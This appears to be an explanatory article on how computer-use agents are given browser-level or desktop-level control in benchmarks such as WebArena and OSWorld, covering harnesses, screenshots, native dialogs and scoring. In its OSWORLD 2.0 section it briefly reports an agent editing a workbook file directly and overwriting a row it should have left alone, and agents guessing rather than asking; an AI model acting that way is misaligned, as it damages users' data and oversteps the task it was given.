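# Browser-level and operating-system-level control in tests of computer-use agents

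## How an agent is given control of a browser or a whole desktop

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating software interfaces made for people. It receives the contents of a screen and responds with clicks, keystrokes and scrolling. Developers use such agents to fill in forms, gather prices from shopping sites or check that a new web application works. Testing an agent requires a harness, which is a program that connects the AI model to the computer. The harness passes observations to the agent, carries out the agent's actions and records the run.

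Whoever builds the harness decides how much of the computer the agent can access. With browser-level control, the harness observes and acts only through a web browser's automation interface, which lets other programs control the browser. With operating-system-level control, the harness observes the whole desktop and can send mouse and keyboard input to any program on it.

Two early benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) became the templates for browser and desktop tests. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests browser agents on 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests desktop agents on 369 tasks on Ubuntu machines with ordinary programs installed, including a browser and an image editor.

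### The agent loop

An AI model can only produce output, such as the word "click" with a pair of coordinates, so the harness has to turn that output into an event on a computer. Google's *Computer use*, the developer documentation for its Gemini models, describes four steps. The developer's program sends the model the task and a screenshot, the model returns an action, the program carries it out, and the program sends back a new screenshot so the model can choose again. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* calls the repeating part the "agent loop". The loop stops when the model returns no further action or when the run reaches a limit, which Xie and colleagues set at 15 steps.

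Xie and colleagues also describe the loop formally as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. The model consists of sets of states S (everything that is true of the computer), observations O and actions A, a transition function T: S × A → S that gives the next state, and a reward function R: S × A → [0, 1] that gives the score. In these terms, a level of control is a choice of O and A, meaning which parts of the state can appear in an observation and which actions exist. Two harnesses can differ in both while running on identical machines, with the same S and T.

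The agent works from screenshots or text snapshots, and the screen can change while the model computes its next action. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give the example of the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement can load over the spot the agent has just chosen, so that the click opens the advertisement. They tested ten open-source browser agents and found the weakness widespread.

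Some agents also take several actions each time they observe the screen. Anthropic's models can return a short sequence of actions in one response, which the harness runs in order. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), the successor to the 2024 benchmark, reports that under a 500-step limit, Claude Opus 4.8 with batching made about 482 tool calls per task in only 103 steps. Batching saves time and money, but the model chooses the later actions in a batch before it can see whether the earlier ones changed the screen.

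### A click on Submit through the browser

Suppose an agent has filled in a web form and has only to press the Submit button at the bottom.

For browser-level control, the harness starts the browser through an automation tool, which is a library of commands for controlling a browser from another program. Playwright is a common choice for testing agents, and Selenium is an older tool for the same job. Playwright can start a browser with a visible window (headed) or without one (headless). Google's sample code turns headless mode off so that the developer can watch. The level of control is the same in both modes because the harness sends commands to the browser through the same interface.

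The harness first needs an observation. In Playwright it gets one from an object called a page, which according to Playwright's *Page* stands for a single browser tab. The harness can ask this object for the page's HTML, for a text outline of its elements or for a screenshot. In the usual terms, these are three different views:

- The DOM, or document object model, is the browser's structured record of the elements on a web page. It holds the Submit button, and also every layout container and script around it.
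- The accessibility tree is a structured list of interface elements that programs expose for screen readers and that harnesses can also read. On a web page it is much shorter than the DOM. The button appears with its role ("button"), its name ("Submit") and its state, for instance whether it is disabled.
- The screenshot shows the page as the browser has drawn it, including colours, pictures and overlaps that the other two views may leave out.

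*Plan-MCTS* (2026), a planning method for web agents, pairs the accessibility tree with a screenshot because the raw DOM contains so much decoration and script. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used harness that supplies the DOM, the accessibility tree and a screenshot. It gets the DOM and the tree through Chrome's developer protocol, the interface behind the browser's debugging tools, and gives every element a unique identifier.

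If the agent has received a list of elements in which the Submit button has the identifier 169, the model can return the command `click("169")`, and the harness must then find the button on the page. Playwright's *Auto-waiting* lists the conditions that must hold before an ordinary click goes ahead: the description matches exactly one element, and that element is visible, has stopped moving, is enabled and has nothing covering it. If the button is below the visible part of the page, Playwright scrolls to it first.

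An agent that works from the screenshot clicks the same button by giving its position. Google's models give positions on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, whatever the size of the screenshot. For a page area of 1440 by 900 pixels, the harness converts the output (500, 667) to the point (720, 600) and calls `page.mouse.click(720, 600)`. Playwright measures these coordinates from the corner of the viewport, the visible part of the page, so the location of the browser window doesn't affect them. The harness sends the event directly to the browser, so the computer's own mouse pointer does not move, and the computer doesn't need to have one.

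Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues show four ways to press a single "Upvote" button: clicking it by identifier, clicking it by coordinates, selecting it and pressing Enter, and running a script that triggers it from inside the page. In *WorkArena* (2024), a benchmark built on the same harness, an evaluator can restrict the agent to a few simple commands or allow it to write code against the whole of Playwright. The term "browser-level control" therefore describes where an agent can act, but not how much help it gets there.

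Playwright helps an agent most when an action fails. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues describe an agent that tries to click a search button hidden behind a menu of suggestions. Playwright blocks the click, and the harness passes the error message to the agent with the next observation. If the agent had clicked by coordinates, the click would have gone to whatever was on top of the button.

### The same click on a desktop

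At operating-system level, the harness starts with a whole computer, usually a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) or a container (a lighter package that shares the host's core system). The example in OpenAI's *Computer use* is a container with an Ubuntu desktop, the Firefox browser and a virtual display (software that replaces a monitor). The harness captures an image of everything on the display. In Xie and colleagues' set-up, this image is 1920 by 1080 pixels and includes the pointer, every open window and the browser's tabs and toolbar.

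If the browser window sits in the top left corner of the screen and its tabs and toolbar take up 90 pixels above the page, the Submit button at (720, 600) on the page is at (720, 690) on the screen. The model has to find the button in a screenshot of the whole screen. The harness then runs `click(720, 690)` through a tool such as PyAutoGUI, a Python library that controls the mouse and keyboard. The tool moves the pointer there and clicks. The operating system sends the click to whichever window is on top at that point. If that is the browser, it matches the point to the Submit button, and the website receives the form as it did before.

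PyAutoGUI does not identify the Submit button as an element, so it performs none of Playwright's checks. If a software-update notice has appeared over the form, the click lands on the notice without returning an error, and the agent can detect the mistake only from the next screenshot. Waiting is also cruder. Google's sample code waits up to five seconds for the page to finish loading and then pauses for one more second, whereas the harness in *OSWORLD 2.0* pauses for three seconds after every action. However, a desktop agent can close the update notice as a person would, while a browser-level agent would not detect it.

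A model can request almost the same actions whether it controls a browser or a whole desktop. OpenAI advises developers to write an "action handler" that translates the same requests (click, type, scroll and so on) into browser or desktop commands, so that the rest of the loop can stay as it is. Google lists 17 actions for desktop control. Its browser list has the same 17 and three more: go to an address, go back and go forward. The browser harness offers these extra commands because a page screenshot doesn't include the address bar or back arrow, which an agent can click on a desktop.

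### Level of control and observation format

The observation format, meaning the form in which an agent receives the screen (pixels, structured text or both), is a separate choice from the level of control. Some agents that work from screenshots control only a browser and others control a whole desktop, and the same is true of agents that read structured text.

| | Pixels only | Structured text, with or without pixels |
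|---|---|---|
| **Browser-level control** | Gemini models run through Playwright, with page screenshots (Google) | Web pages as accessibility trees with numbered elements (Zhou and colleagues) |
| **Operating-system-level control** | Screenshots of the full desktop (*OSWORLD 2.0*) | Accessibility tree of the desktop, alone or with a screenshot (Xie and colleagues) |

People tend to overlook the top left cell. *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) presents Google DeepMind's first dedicated model of this kind. The model took in screenshots, with only the page's address as added text, and returned clicks. But it was a browser model, which Google DeepMind described as "not yet optimized for desktop OS-level control". A year later, Google's documentation listed browser, mobile and desktop environments for the Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models.

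The bottom right cell depends on the operating system. Windows, macOS and Ubuntu each have an accessibility service, through which programs describe their windows, menus and buttons to screen readers. Xie and colleagues read this information on Ubuntu and Windows. The full tree ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), so they cut it down to a table of each element's type, name, text, position and size. They warn that the quality varies between applications, depending on how carefully the developers labelled their controls. Web pages have a similar weakness, but the harness can use the DOM instead.

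Input format can affect results considerably even when the level of control stays the same. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4V completed 5.26% of the tasks from screenshots alone and 12.17% when it also received the accessibility tree, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did about equally well either way. A comparison between a browser agent and a desktop agent is therefore hard to interpret if the two also receive different input formats, as they did in *SCUBA* (Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which tested both kinds of agent on the same business software.

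"Headless" is also confusing because it has two meanings. A headless browser draws no window. *OSWORLD 2.0* runs "headlessly" on rented cloud machines in the sense that no physical monitor is attached. The machines still run a complete desktop with a visible browser window, and the agent receives pictures of both.

### Two hard cases

Real harnesses mix browser-level and desktop-level tools. Xie and colleagues run a visible Chrome browser inside a virtual machine, but they also open Chrome's debugging port, forward it to the host computer and connect Playwright to it there. The definitions need to make clear whether a setup like this counts as a desktop test or a browser test.

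A test gives the agent operating-system-level control if the agent receives the whole desktop and acts with a mouse and keyboard, even if evaluators use Playwright to inspect the browser after the agent has finished. Browser-level control requires the harness to observe and act only through the automation interface. Passing the page's DOM to the agent during a desktop test would give it a richer observation format, but its control would still be at the operating-system level. If the agent could also click elements through the debugging port, it would have both kinds of control, and an accurate description of the test would have to name both. Using a virtual machine doesn't determine the level of control. Many evaluators run Playwright inside one for safety, and an agent that can reach only the browser still has browser-level control.

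A desktop agent may also have a terminal, a window for typing text commands. The instructions for Anthropic's first desktop tool, released in 2024, included the line "You do not have access to a terminal or applications menu," according to Willison, a software developer who published them. Current agents use terminals heavily. Across the runs analysed in *OSWORLD 2.0*, terminal commands made up 24.7% of all actions and mouse clicks made up 27.4%. GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, programming interfaces and direct file operations. Claude Opus 4.7 devoted about 37% to that kind of work and 37% to the graphical interface. These figures come from one run per model, so they do not show which approach works better.

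An agent that opens a terminal window and types into it is still using operating-system-level control, because the terminal is a program on the desktop like any other. If the harness also supplies a separate tool that runs commands without going through the screen, evaluators should report that tool separately, because the level of control does not cover it.

Even where the label is clear, access to a terminal changes what a score means. An agent that has to rename forty files can use the file manager or type one command, and a check of the finished folder will accept both. If the agent types the command, the test provides no evidence that it can use a file manager. *OSWORLD 2.0* accounts for this in its analysis of failures by marking a task's intended difficulty "untested" if the agent took a shortcut past it. Whether accepting shortcuts is a defect depends on the test's purpose. It may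 not matter to an employer who wants the files renamed, but it should matter a lot to someone who needs to know whether an agent can operate a program that has no command-line equivalent.

### Coverage gaps

The choice between browser and desktop also depends on the purpose of the test. A test has a coverage gap when it cannot present, observe or act on tasks or interface elements that matter in the intended use. A browser test cannot present a task in a desktop spreadsheet program, and it may fail to observe a dialog that the browser draws outside the page. The harness may also lack a command for the action that a visible element requires. For example, Xie and colleagues point out that earlier web benchmarks, including WebArena, had trouble with right-clicks and with holding down the control key to select several items.

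Whether a gap in a test matters depends on how the agent will be used. A browser test may cover everything that matters to a company that wants an agent for staff who work all day in one web application. If the agent will copy figures from a website into a spreadsheet on the user's own computer, the same test leaves out the spreadsheet work. Desktop tests also have gaps. Xie and colleagues' main set of tasks runs on Ubuntu with the free LibreOffice suite, so an office that uses Excel on Windows would learn less from it than the phrase "whole desktop" suggests.

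## What browser automation misses on the web itself

A browser test can miss parts of a task even when every task takes place on a website. Someone who submits an expense claim online works mostly in the page, but may also pick a receipt in a file window, answer a warning or save the finished claim as a PDF. These steps use native interface elements, which are menus, dialogs and windows that belong to the browser or operating system rather than the web page. An agent with browser-level control may be unable to see or click them.

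### Why a page screenshot can omit an open menu

Suppose an order form has a drop-down field for the customer's country. The site's developers can build the list from ordinary page elements, which the browser draws with the rest of the page, or they can use `<select>`, HTML's built-in drop-down. With `<select>`, the page supplies only the choices, and the browser determines how to display them. Some browsers open the list in a separate operating-system window on top of the page.

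A drop-down list of countries may open in a separate window that looks like part of the page to a person at the monitor. But the harness takes screenshots through Playwright, which captures only the page and leaves out that window. When an agent that works from screenshots clicks the field, the list opens, but the next screenshot still shows the field closed. The country names are in the DOM, so an agent that receives structured text may still be able to read them.

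Pike filed a Firefox bug report, *marionette.screenshot can't get hold of popups*, because Marionette, the browser's automation interface, left a security pop-up out of its screenshots. Henrik Skupin then reproduced the fault with a page containing only a drop-down with one option. Matt Woodrow explained that a drawing of the normal window could not include the pop-up because it was a separate window, which could even extend past the edge of the browser. The bug report was still open nine years later. The screenshots also omitted dialogs, because Firefox handles dialogs in its main process and the screenshot command draws only the process that holds the page.

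In a "Known Issues" note in computer-use-preview, the repository for its Playwright sample code, Google warns that some operating systems draw drop-down menus themselves, so the agent can't send the model a correct screenshot. Developers can avoid this by switching to Browserbase, a service that runs browsers in the cloud, or by inserting the proxy-select script, which replaces a native drop-down with one made of page elements. The script does not always work, and Google recommends Browserbase.

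The problem remains even when the browser runs with a visible window. On an affected system, a developer can see the list open on the monitor, but the list is missing from the screenshot the model receives.

Only some set-ups have this fault. Skupin noted that Chrome did capture the menu, at least when a test controlled the browser through WebDriver (a standard interface for browser automation), and Google's warning covers only some operating systems. Moving a test to another machine can therefore change what it covers, even if the tasks stay the same. Evaluators can check for the fault by opening a drop-down on a trial page and comparing the harness's screenshot with one taken by the operating system.

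### Imitations built into the page

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *ScaleCUA* while collecting screenshots to train a family of open-source agents. They found that Selenium and Playwright both omit browser elements outside the DOM, and complained that earlier papers on web agents had not addressed this. They divided the missing elements into two classes, according to whether the agent deliberately brings them up.

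Context menus, tabs and the back and forward buttons are predictable, because they matter only when the agent tries to use them. An agent that never sees a back button has no chance to learn what it does. Liu and colleagues limited their automated data collection to left-clicks so that no context menu could open unseen. This made the recorded behaviour less varied, so they also collected more web sessions in browsers on ordinary desktops.

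Dialogs and native drop-downs are unpredictable because they can appear in the middle of a task that wasn't meant to involve them. Liu and colleagues consider this class of problem more serious. If a dialog blocks the page and the agent can't see it, the agent can't finish the task, and the failure lowers the agent's score even though the harness caused it.

An unchanged screenshot can also lead an agent to undo or repeat work. In one of Liu and colleagues' Android examples, their agent had to take a single photo. It pressed the shutter correctly, but the screen showed no obvious change, so it pressed again several times. A drop-down list that opens outside the screenshot gives just as little feedback, and a second click may close it.

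Liu and colleagues' solution was to build imitations of the unpredictable elements into the page:

- For a drop-down, a script changes the `size` attribute of the `<select>` element, which makes the browser lay out the choices as a list inside the page. The script later restores the original field.
- For a dialog, a script copies the contents, dismisses the real dialog and puts a lookalike on the page. The buttons on the lookalike do nothing.

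The imitation drop-down preserves most of the original task, since the agent still has to read the list and click the right country. The imitation dialog preserves much less. Suppose a site displays the question "Delete this order?" and the script dismisses the real dialog, which the site treats as Cancel. The agent sees the question only afterwards, and clicking OK on the copy cannot delete the order. Such a run may show whether the agent notices and reads a dialog, but it cannot show whether the agent can complete a task that depends on the answer.

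Olli Pettay raised a more general objection in the discussion of Pike's report. He pointed out that a proposed workaround, which kept Firefox's pop-ups open longer than usual, "wouldn't test what we ship". The same problem arises when agents are tested in a modified browser but will later work in unmodified ones.

### Substitute commands

When a task involves an element that browser automation misses, many harnesses give the agent a command that replaces the steps a user would perform on screen. In a file upload, for example, a user clicks "Choose file" to attach a receipt to an expense claim, and the operating system opens a file window. The user then finds the right folder, selects the March receipt rather than the April one, and clicks "Open".

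Selenium cannot interact with the window where a user chooses a file to upload, so its documentation includes a method for uploading files without opening that window. The program finds the upload field on the page and sends it the file's full path, for example `/home/user/receipts/march.pdf`. Then it clicks the submit button. The website receives the same file as it would from a user.

A harness that offers this command still tests whether the agent can find the upload field, give the right path and submit the form, but not whether it can search through folders or recover after opening the wrong one. If the task description includes the path, the agent also doesn't have to work out which file to attach.

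Other harnesses have no upload command. Pydantic's *Playwright Browser* documentation lists uploads among the limitations of a component that connects AI models to the Chromium browser. Filing an expense claim with a receipt on the same website is therefore easier for an agent than for a person in one harness and impossible for the agent in another.

Drop-downs have a substitute command too. Pydantic's component includes `select_option`, which sets the value of a `<select>` field directly. *Avenir-Web* (2026) describes a screenshot-based web agent whose instructions require the model to use a "select" action and forbid it to click a drop-down open. The list never opens, so its absence from the screenshot no longer causes an error. However, an agent without structured text then has to choose an option it may not have seen. It might request "Germany" when the option is labeled "Federal Republic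 of Germany".

Evaluators can also withhold ready-made commands. For a benchmark run of its computer-use model, Google excluded "search" and "navigate" and deleted every sentence about them from the model's instructions. Withholding a command makes a test stricter only if the agent has another way to do the same thing. For example, without `select_option`, an agent whose screenshots omit open menus would have to pick a country from a list it can't see.

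### Dialogs, downloads and other browser windows

Websites can open three simple kinds of dialog: an alert displays a message, a confirm dialog offers OK and Cancel, and a prompt has a box for text. The page stops until the user responds. Playwright's *Dialogs* says Playwright dismisses all three automatically unless the developer registers a handler, a piece of code that runs when a dialog opens. According to Playwright's *Dialog*, the handler must accept or dismiss the dialog, or the page freezes and the agent's click never finishes. The handler can also read the message, so a harness could pass the message to the model and wait for a decision.

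Pydantic's component instead requires the agent to call `handle_next_dialog` before the click that opens the dialog. Otherwise, the harness dismisses the dialog. An agent that clicks "Delete order" without doing so finds the order still there. It must then guess that a dialog opened, say in advance that it will accept the next one, and click again. The test doesn't check whether the agent can read the question and decide whether to agree, as a user must. That skill matters a good deal when the dialog is the last warning before a deletion or a payment. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) lists a similar command, `handle_dialog`, that lets an agent accept or dismiss a dialog and supply text for a prompt.

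Browsers can also warn users who are about to leave a page with unsaved changes. By default, Playwright's command for closing a page skips the site's code for this warning, so closing a page with the default setting doesn't test whether an agent would heed the warning.

A browser normally shows a download's progress and sometimes opens a window for choosing a name and folder. Playwright can pass the downloaded file to the harness, which saves it where the developer has specified. The agent sees neither the browser's download list nor a save window, so the test doesn't measure whether it can check that the right file arrived and find it afterwards. Pydantic's component blocks all downloads, so an agent using it can open an invoice page but cannot save the invoice as a file.

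When a site requests the user's location, camera or microphone, the browser shows a permission prompt outside the page, usually near the address bar. With Playwright, a harness can grant permissions when it sets up the browser, so that a store finder, for example, shows nearby shops without a prompt. But the developer has then already made the choice that a user would face, so the test does not show whether the agent would give its location to a site that did not need it.

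Playwright can also substitute for printing by switching a page to its print styles or writing it to a PDF file. The agent may see how the page would look on paper, but it does not see the print window, where a user chooses the printer, the page range and the orientation. *Building Browser Agents* uses a print view to strip out advertisements and navigation so that the model has less to read.

Most websites put their login form in the page, where a browser-level agent can fill it in. Two other password prompts are native to the browser: its own username and password box, which some internal company sites still use, and the window that offers saved passwords. Playwright can supply a username and password for the login box in advance. Pydantic avoids the login entirely. A person signs in once in a visible browser, the developer saves the cookies, and later runs start with the account already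 open. This is sensible because the model never needs the password, but the test then leaves out signing in, even on sites where the login form is part of the page.

Browser extensions are small programs that users add to a browser, such as ad blockers and password managers. Their buttons are in the toolbar, which a page screenshot doesn't include. Playwright can connect to an extension's background page in Chromium, but only to the part that users don't see. Pydantic's component normally launches a new browser for each run, so a user's extensions are absent unless the developer adds them. Without them, the test doesn't cover using an extension or coping with its side effects, such as an ad blocker hiding part of a page.

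Tabs are easier to replace. Both *Building Browser Agents* and Pydantic give the agent commands to list, open, select and close them. These commands can still change the task. When a payment page opens in a second tab, a user sees it immediately, but Pydantic's commands keep acting on the first tab until the agent lists the open tabs and selects the new one.

A harness can even remove obstacles that belong to the page. With Playwright, a developer can register code that closes a "Sign up to the newsletter" box whenever it gets in the way of an action. This is useful for testing a website, but in a test of an agent it does part of the agent's work. The instructions in *Avenir-Web* tell the model to close such boxes and cookie banners itself before doing anything else.

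### WebArena-Lite-v2

Liu and colleagues also tried to make a benchmark whose tasks agents could complete either through an automation tool or in a browser on a desktop. They started from WebArena-Lite, a 165-task subset of WebArena, because many of WebArena's tasks repeat the same template. Their revised version, WebArena-Lite-v2, has 154 tasks.

Liu and colleagues call the two settings "headless" and "headed". In the headless setting, an automation tool captures only the page, while the headed setting is a browser on a desktop, with its tabs and toolbar in view. Playwright uses these terms differently, and the distinction here is closer to that between browser-level and operating-system-level control.

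Liu and colleagues removed 11 tasks because each required several tabs. An agent that sees only the page has no tab bar to click, and they wanted every task to be solvable without special web commands for switching tabs, going back or opening an address. Each remaining task has at least one solution that uses ordinary mouse and keyboard actions in both settings. The agent can also find everything it needs on the screen, without the DOM.

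Some tasks needed new instructions. One asked the agent to repost a picture from a costume contest in another forum. In a desktop browser, a user can right-click the picture and copy its address. The automation setting offered no way to extract the address, so Liu and colleagues changed the task. An agent that received the DOM could have read the address there, but Liu and colleagues designed the benchmark for agents that work from pixels. The researchers also reviewed the instructions and grading rules of all the other tasks, mostly to correct errors, clarify the wording and accept more valid answers. For the automation setting, they added fixes for drop-downs and dialogs.

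These changes are reasonable, because a task that is impossible in one setting would distort a comparison between the two. But they also remove some of the differences that an evaluator might want to measure. The benchmark no longer requires tabs or context menus, so equal scores in the two settings would not show that an agent can manage without them. The 11 deleted tasks, about 7% of the set, also don't indicate how often people need several tabs in their own work, since an office worker's tasks may be quite different from WebArena's.

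Liu and colleagues say that the design allows researchers to compare the two settings, but they published no side-by-side scores. They report one web score for each agent with a limit of 15 steps and another with a limit of 50. The abstract of the conference version, *ScaleCUA* (2026), likewise reports a single gain on the benchmark. The published scores therefore do not show how much an agent loses when it can see only the page, although Liu and colleagues recommend running web tasks on a desktop in future.

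### When patches are good enough

A supporter of browser-level tests can reply that developers can patch most of these gaps and that the remaining elements are rare. This is convincing when the agent will be used in the same harness it was tested in. If a company's product controls Chromium through Playwright and sets every drop-down with `select_option`, its agent will never open a native list, so a test that required it to would measure a skill the product doesn't use.

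The reply is much weaker if the same model will later operate an employee's own browser, where it will encounter the file and print windows and may not have the substitute commands. A good browser-test score would still be evidence that the model can navigate the website, but the evaluator would need separate evidence of how it handles the native elements.

Patches can also fail. Google warns that its drop-down script sometimes doesn't work, and an imitation dialog can't pass on the agent's answer if its buttons do nothing. Both faults can look like mistakes by the model, so evaluators should examine the screenshots from failed runs, ideally beside pictures of the whole screen, before blaming the agent.

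Liu and colleagues report no further problems of this kind in their evaluation, but their web benchmark covers only WebArena's five sites. Someone testing an agent for an accounts department should list the tasks its staff actually do and mark those that involve an attachment, a confirmation or a printout.

The share of tasks that involve a native element matters more here than the share of clicks. If 2% of an agent's actions involve a native element, a typical task takes 30 actions, and the elements occur independently, about 45% of tasks will include at least one (1 − 0.98³⁰). In practice, native elements will cluster in certain tasks, which could make the share smaller. But if a payment system opens a confirm dialog before every transfer, an agent that cannot answer the dialog will fail every transfer, even if it handles every other action correctly.

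## Native applications, files and tasks that cross programs

Many computer tasks extend beyond the browser. An office worker might download a price list, copy part of it into a spreadsheet program and change the printer settings before printing the result. A browser-level harness can reach only the download, because the other steps take place outside the browser, and changing the web page cannot bring them into the test.

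### What a browser-level test cannot ask for

A browser-level agent can't start an installed program such as a video editor or an accounting package, so an evaluator can't ask it to use one to trim a clip or close the month's books. The agent can download and upload files through the browser, but it can't move old ones into an archive or work out which of three copies is the latest.

An agent limited to browser-level control also cannot change system settings. A harness can make web pages behave as if the computer were in Tokyo, which may be enough to test a calendar site. But the agent has not changed the computer's time zone, and the test provides no evidence that it could find the setting.

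On a desktop, one window can cover another, and the operating system sends keystrokes to whichever window is active. An agent that doesn't switch windows can type a bank balance into a chat message. Browser tabs cause a milder version of this problem.

In a browser test, the agent can use the clipboard only to copy between web pages. On a desktop, it can also copy between unrelated programs, and the result depends on both programs. Spreadsheet cells pasted into a letter may appear as a table, plain text or a picture, and the agent has to notice if the form is wrong.

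Some tasks that cross programs can be partly reproduced in a browser. An agent that reads an order number in an email program and types it into a stock-control program has to remember the number, and an evaluator can test that memory just as well with two websites. The browser version leaves out the files, windows and formats that connect the two programs.

### Correcting an invoice

Suppose a freelance designer drafts an invoice in a client's billing portal and enters 12 hours instead of 10. At €80 an hour, the total comes to €960 when it should be €800. The designer tells the agent to download the draft as an Excel file, correct it in LibreOffice Calc (a free spreadsheet program), save it as `invoice-0417-corrected.xlsx` in the folder `Invoices/July`, and upload the new file to the portal.

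| Step on a desktop | With browser-level control |
|---|---|
| 1. Sign in to the portal and open the draft | Reachable |
| 2. Download the file and see where the browser put it | Replaced: the harness saves the file in a place the developer chose |
| 3. Find the file in the file manager and open it in Calc | Unreachable |
| 4. Change 12 hours to 10 and check the total | Unreachable |
| 5. Save the file under the new name in `Invoices/July` | Unreachable |
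| 6. Switch back to the browser window | Unreachable: the harness shows no other window to switch from |
| 7. Pick the corrected file in the file window | Replaced: the harness attaches the file by its path |
| 8. Submit the form and read the confirmation | Reachable |

A browser-level agent gets stuck after the download because the corrected file it is supposed to upload doesn't exist yet. The evaluator could put a corrected copy on the computer beforehand and ask the agent only to attach it, but the test would then leave out the correction. The harness could instead let the agent change the quantity with a short script, but the agent would then have more than browser-level control.

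Splitting the job into two browser tasks would also remove the mistakes that occur between programs. After step 5, the computer holds two nearly identical invoices in different folders, and an agent that has corrected the spreadsheet can still upload the old one. When the agent saves, Calc may show a prompt to keep the Excel format or switch to its own, and the portal may reject a file in the wrong format. If the portal exported the total as a plain number instead of a formula, changing the hours won't update it, and the agent has to notice that the total is still €960.

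A desktop test can catch all of these errors with a final-state check, which grades the run by inspecting files, databases or settings afterward. The check would look for the new file in `Invoices/July`, read the hours and the total, and compare the file with the copy the portal received.

### The tasks in OSWorld

The 369 tasks in OSWorld, the desktop benchmark from Xie and colleagues, fall into six groups:

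- 117 tasks use LibreOffice: 47 involve spreadsheets, 47 presentations and 23 text documents.
- 101 tasks are workflows that cross two or more programs.
- 49 tasks use GIMP, an image editor, or VS Code, a program for writing software.
- 46 tasks use the Chrome browser.
- 32 tasks use the media player VLC or the email program Thunderbird.
- 24 tasks concern the operating system itself, including its files and settings.

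Only about one OSWorld task in eight is set in the browser alone. Most of the tasks are small. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), which describes a large repair of the benchmark, mentions tasks such as double-spacing two paragraphs, resizing an image and turning off Bluetooth. In another task, the agent must copy a screenshot from the desktop to the cursor's position in an open document. A harness confined to the browser could not present the desktop icon or the document.

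When Xie and colleagues published OSWorld in 2024, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks and people completed about 72%. By July 2025, after XLANG Lab had addressed about 300 reported faults in the benchmark, the best agent reached 60.76%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results, listed the Intelligence-Indeed Agent first in August 2026 with 90.2%. Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% in a single run, without the accessibility tree or a separate channel for running code.

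Those scores count a task as completed if the final state is right. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) instead divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses AI models to judge whether the agent met each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% by this method, against 83.4% on OSWorld. An agent can evidently finish a task without doing everything the evaluators expected along the way, though some of the difference may come from the AI judges.

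Agents now score above the human level on OSWorld, so evaluators can no longer learn much from the benchmark about which agent is better. It also doesn't measure how agents handle longer jobs, since the typical task takes a person about two minutes. Tasks involve an average of only 1.35 programs or services.

### Longer workflows in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWORLD 2.0*, released in June 2026, has fewer tasks but much longer ones. Its 108 workflows take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The agent works on a real desktop with programs such as LibreOffice, the video editor Shotcut, the audio editor REAPER and the sheet music editor MuseScore. It can also use 31 websites that the developers host, including an email service, a bank and a team chat.

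In one task, the agent has to submit a travel expense claim. It reads the rules in a PDF, finds receipts in the email account, matches them to charges on the bank's site and copies personal details from an earlier claim. A new email can arrive while it works and change what it should claim. If the evidence is incomplete or contradictory, the agent should ask the user before submitting.

In another task, the agent must enter approved purchases in a workbook while colleagues change the budget and the permitted suppliers through messages in another program. GPT-5.5 edited the data inside the workbook file directly and overwrote a row it should have left alone. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed one colleague's approval.

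*OSWORLD 2.0* reports that 64.8% of its tasks require at least two applications or services. This figure doesn't show how many tasks need a desktop, because the developers counted every self-hosted website as a separate service. A task that uses only the email site and the bank's site crosses two services without leaving the browser. A task in a single program may also be impossible at browser level, such as one in FreeCAD, an engineering design program, where the agent has to rebuild a metal bracket from a technical drawing.

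Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the first published results. Using its highest reasoning setting and up to 500 steps per task, it fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% partial credit. In the developers' breakdown by task length, no model completed a task that would take a person more than 163 minutes.

The developers found that agents often failed because they lost track of an instruction, missed a message that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check their work, but seldom because they couldn't click or write code. Long tasks on websites would expose many of the same weaknesses, so these low scores don't show that agents find native programs themselves difficult.

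### Full completion and partial credit

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the benchmark, defines full completion as the share of tasks in which an agent passes every checkpoint. Partial credit is the average fraction of checkpoints that an agent passes per task. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and some checkpoints carry more weight than others.

An agent can earn a high partial score and still finish few tasks. If a task had 27 independent, equally weighted checkpoints and the agent had a 95% chance of passing each one, its average partial score would be 95%, but it would pass all 27 only about 25% of the time (0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25). Real checkpoints aren't independent, since one early mistake can spoil several later results and an agent that understands a task well may get everything right.

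Agents can also rank differently on the two measures. In the first results, GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 when both could send several actions at once (49.5% against 48.9%), but it completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%).

Scores have risen considerably since June. The table below gives the first result for Claude Opus 4.8 and later results. Those for GPT-5.6 Sol, Muse Spark 1.3 and Claude Opus 5 come from the *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard published by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the benchmark. Those for Sai and Claude Fable 5.1 come from Steel.dev's *osworld 2*, a list that includes scores reported by the companies themselves.

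| Agent | Tasks fully completed | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% |

The order of the top few agents is uncertain. Anthropic ran Claude Fable 5.1 on modified tasks with modified grading. Snorkel AI's leaderboard has a second entry for Claude Opus 5 at the same reasoning setting, with only 31.4% full completion and 68.3% partial credit, and with no explanation for the difference. Steel.dev warns that the June and August releases of the benchmark differ in tasks and grading. In early December 2026, the leaderboard had no results for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

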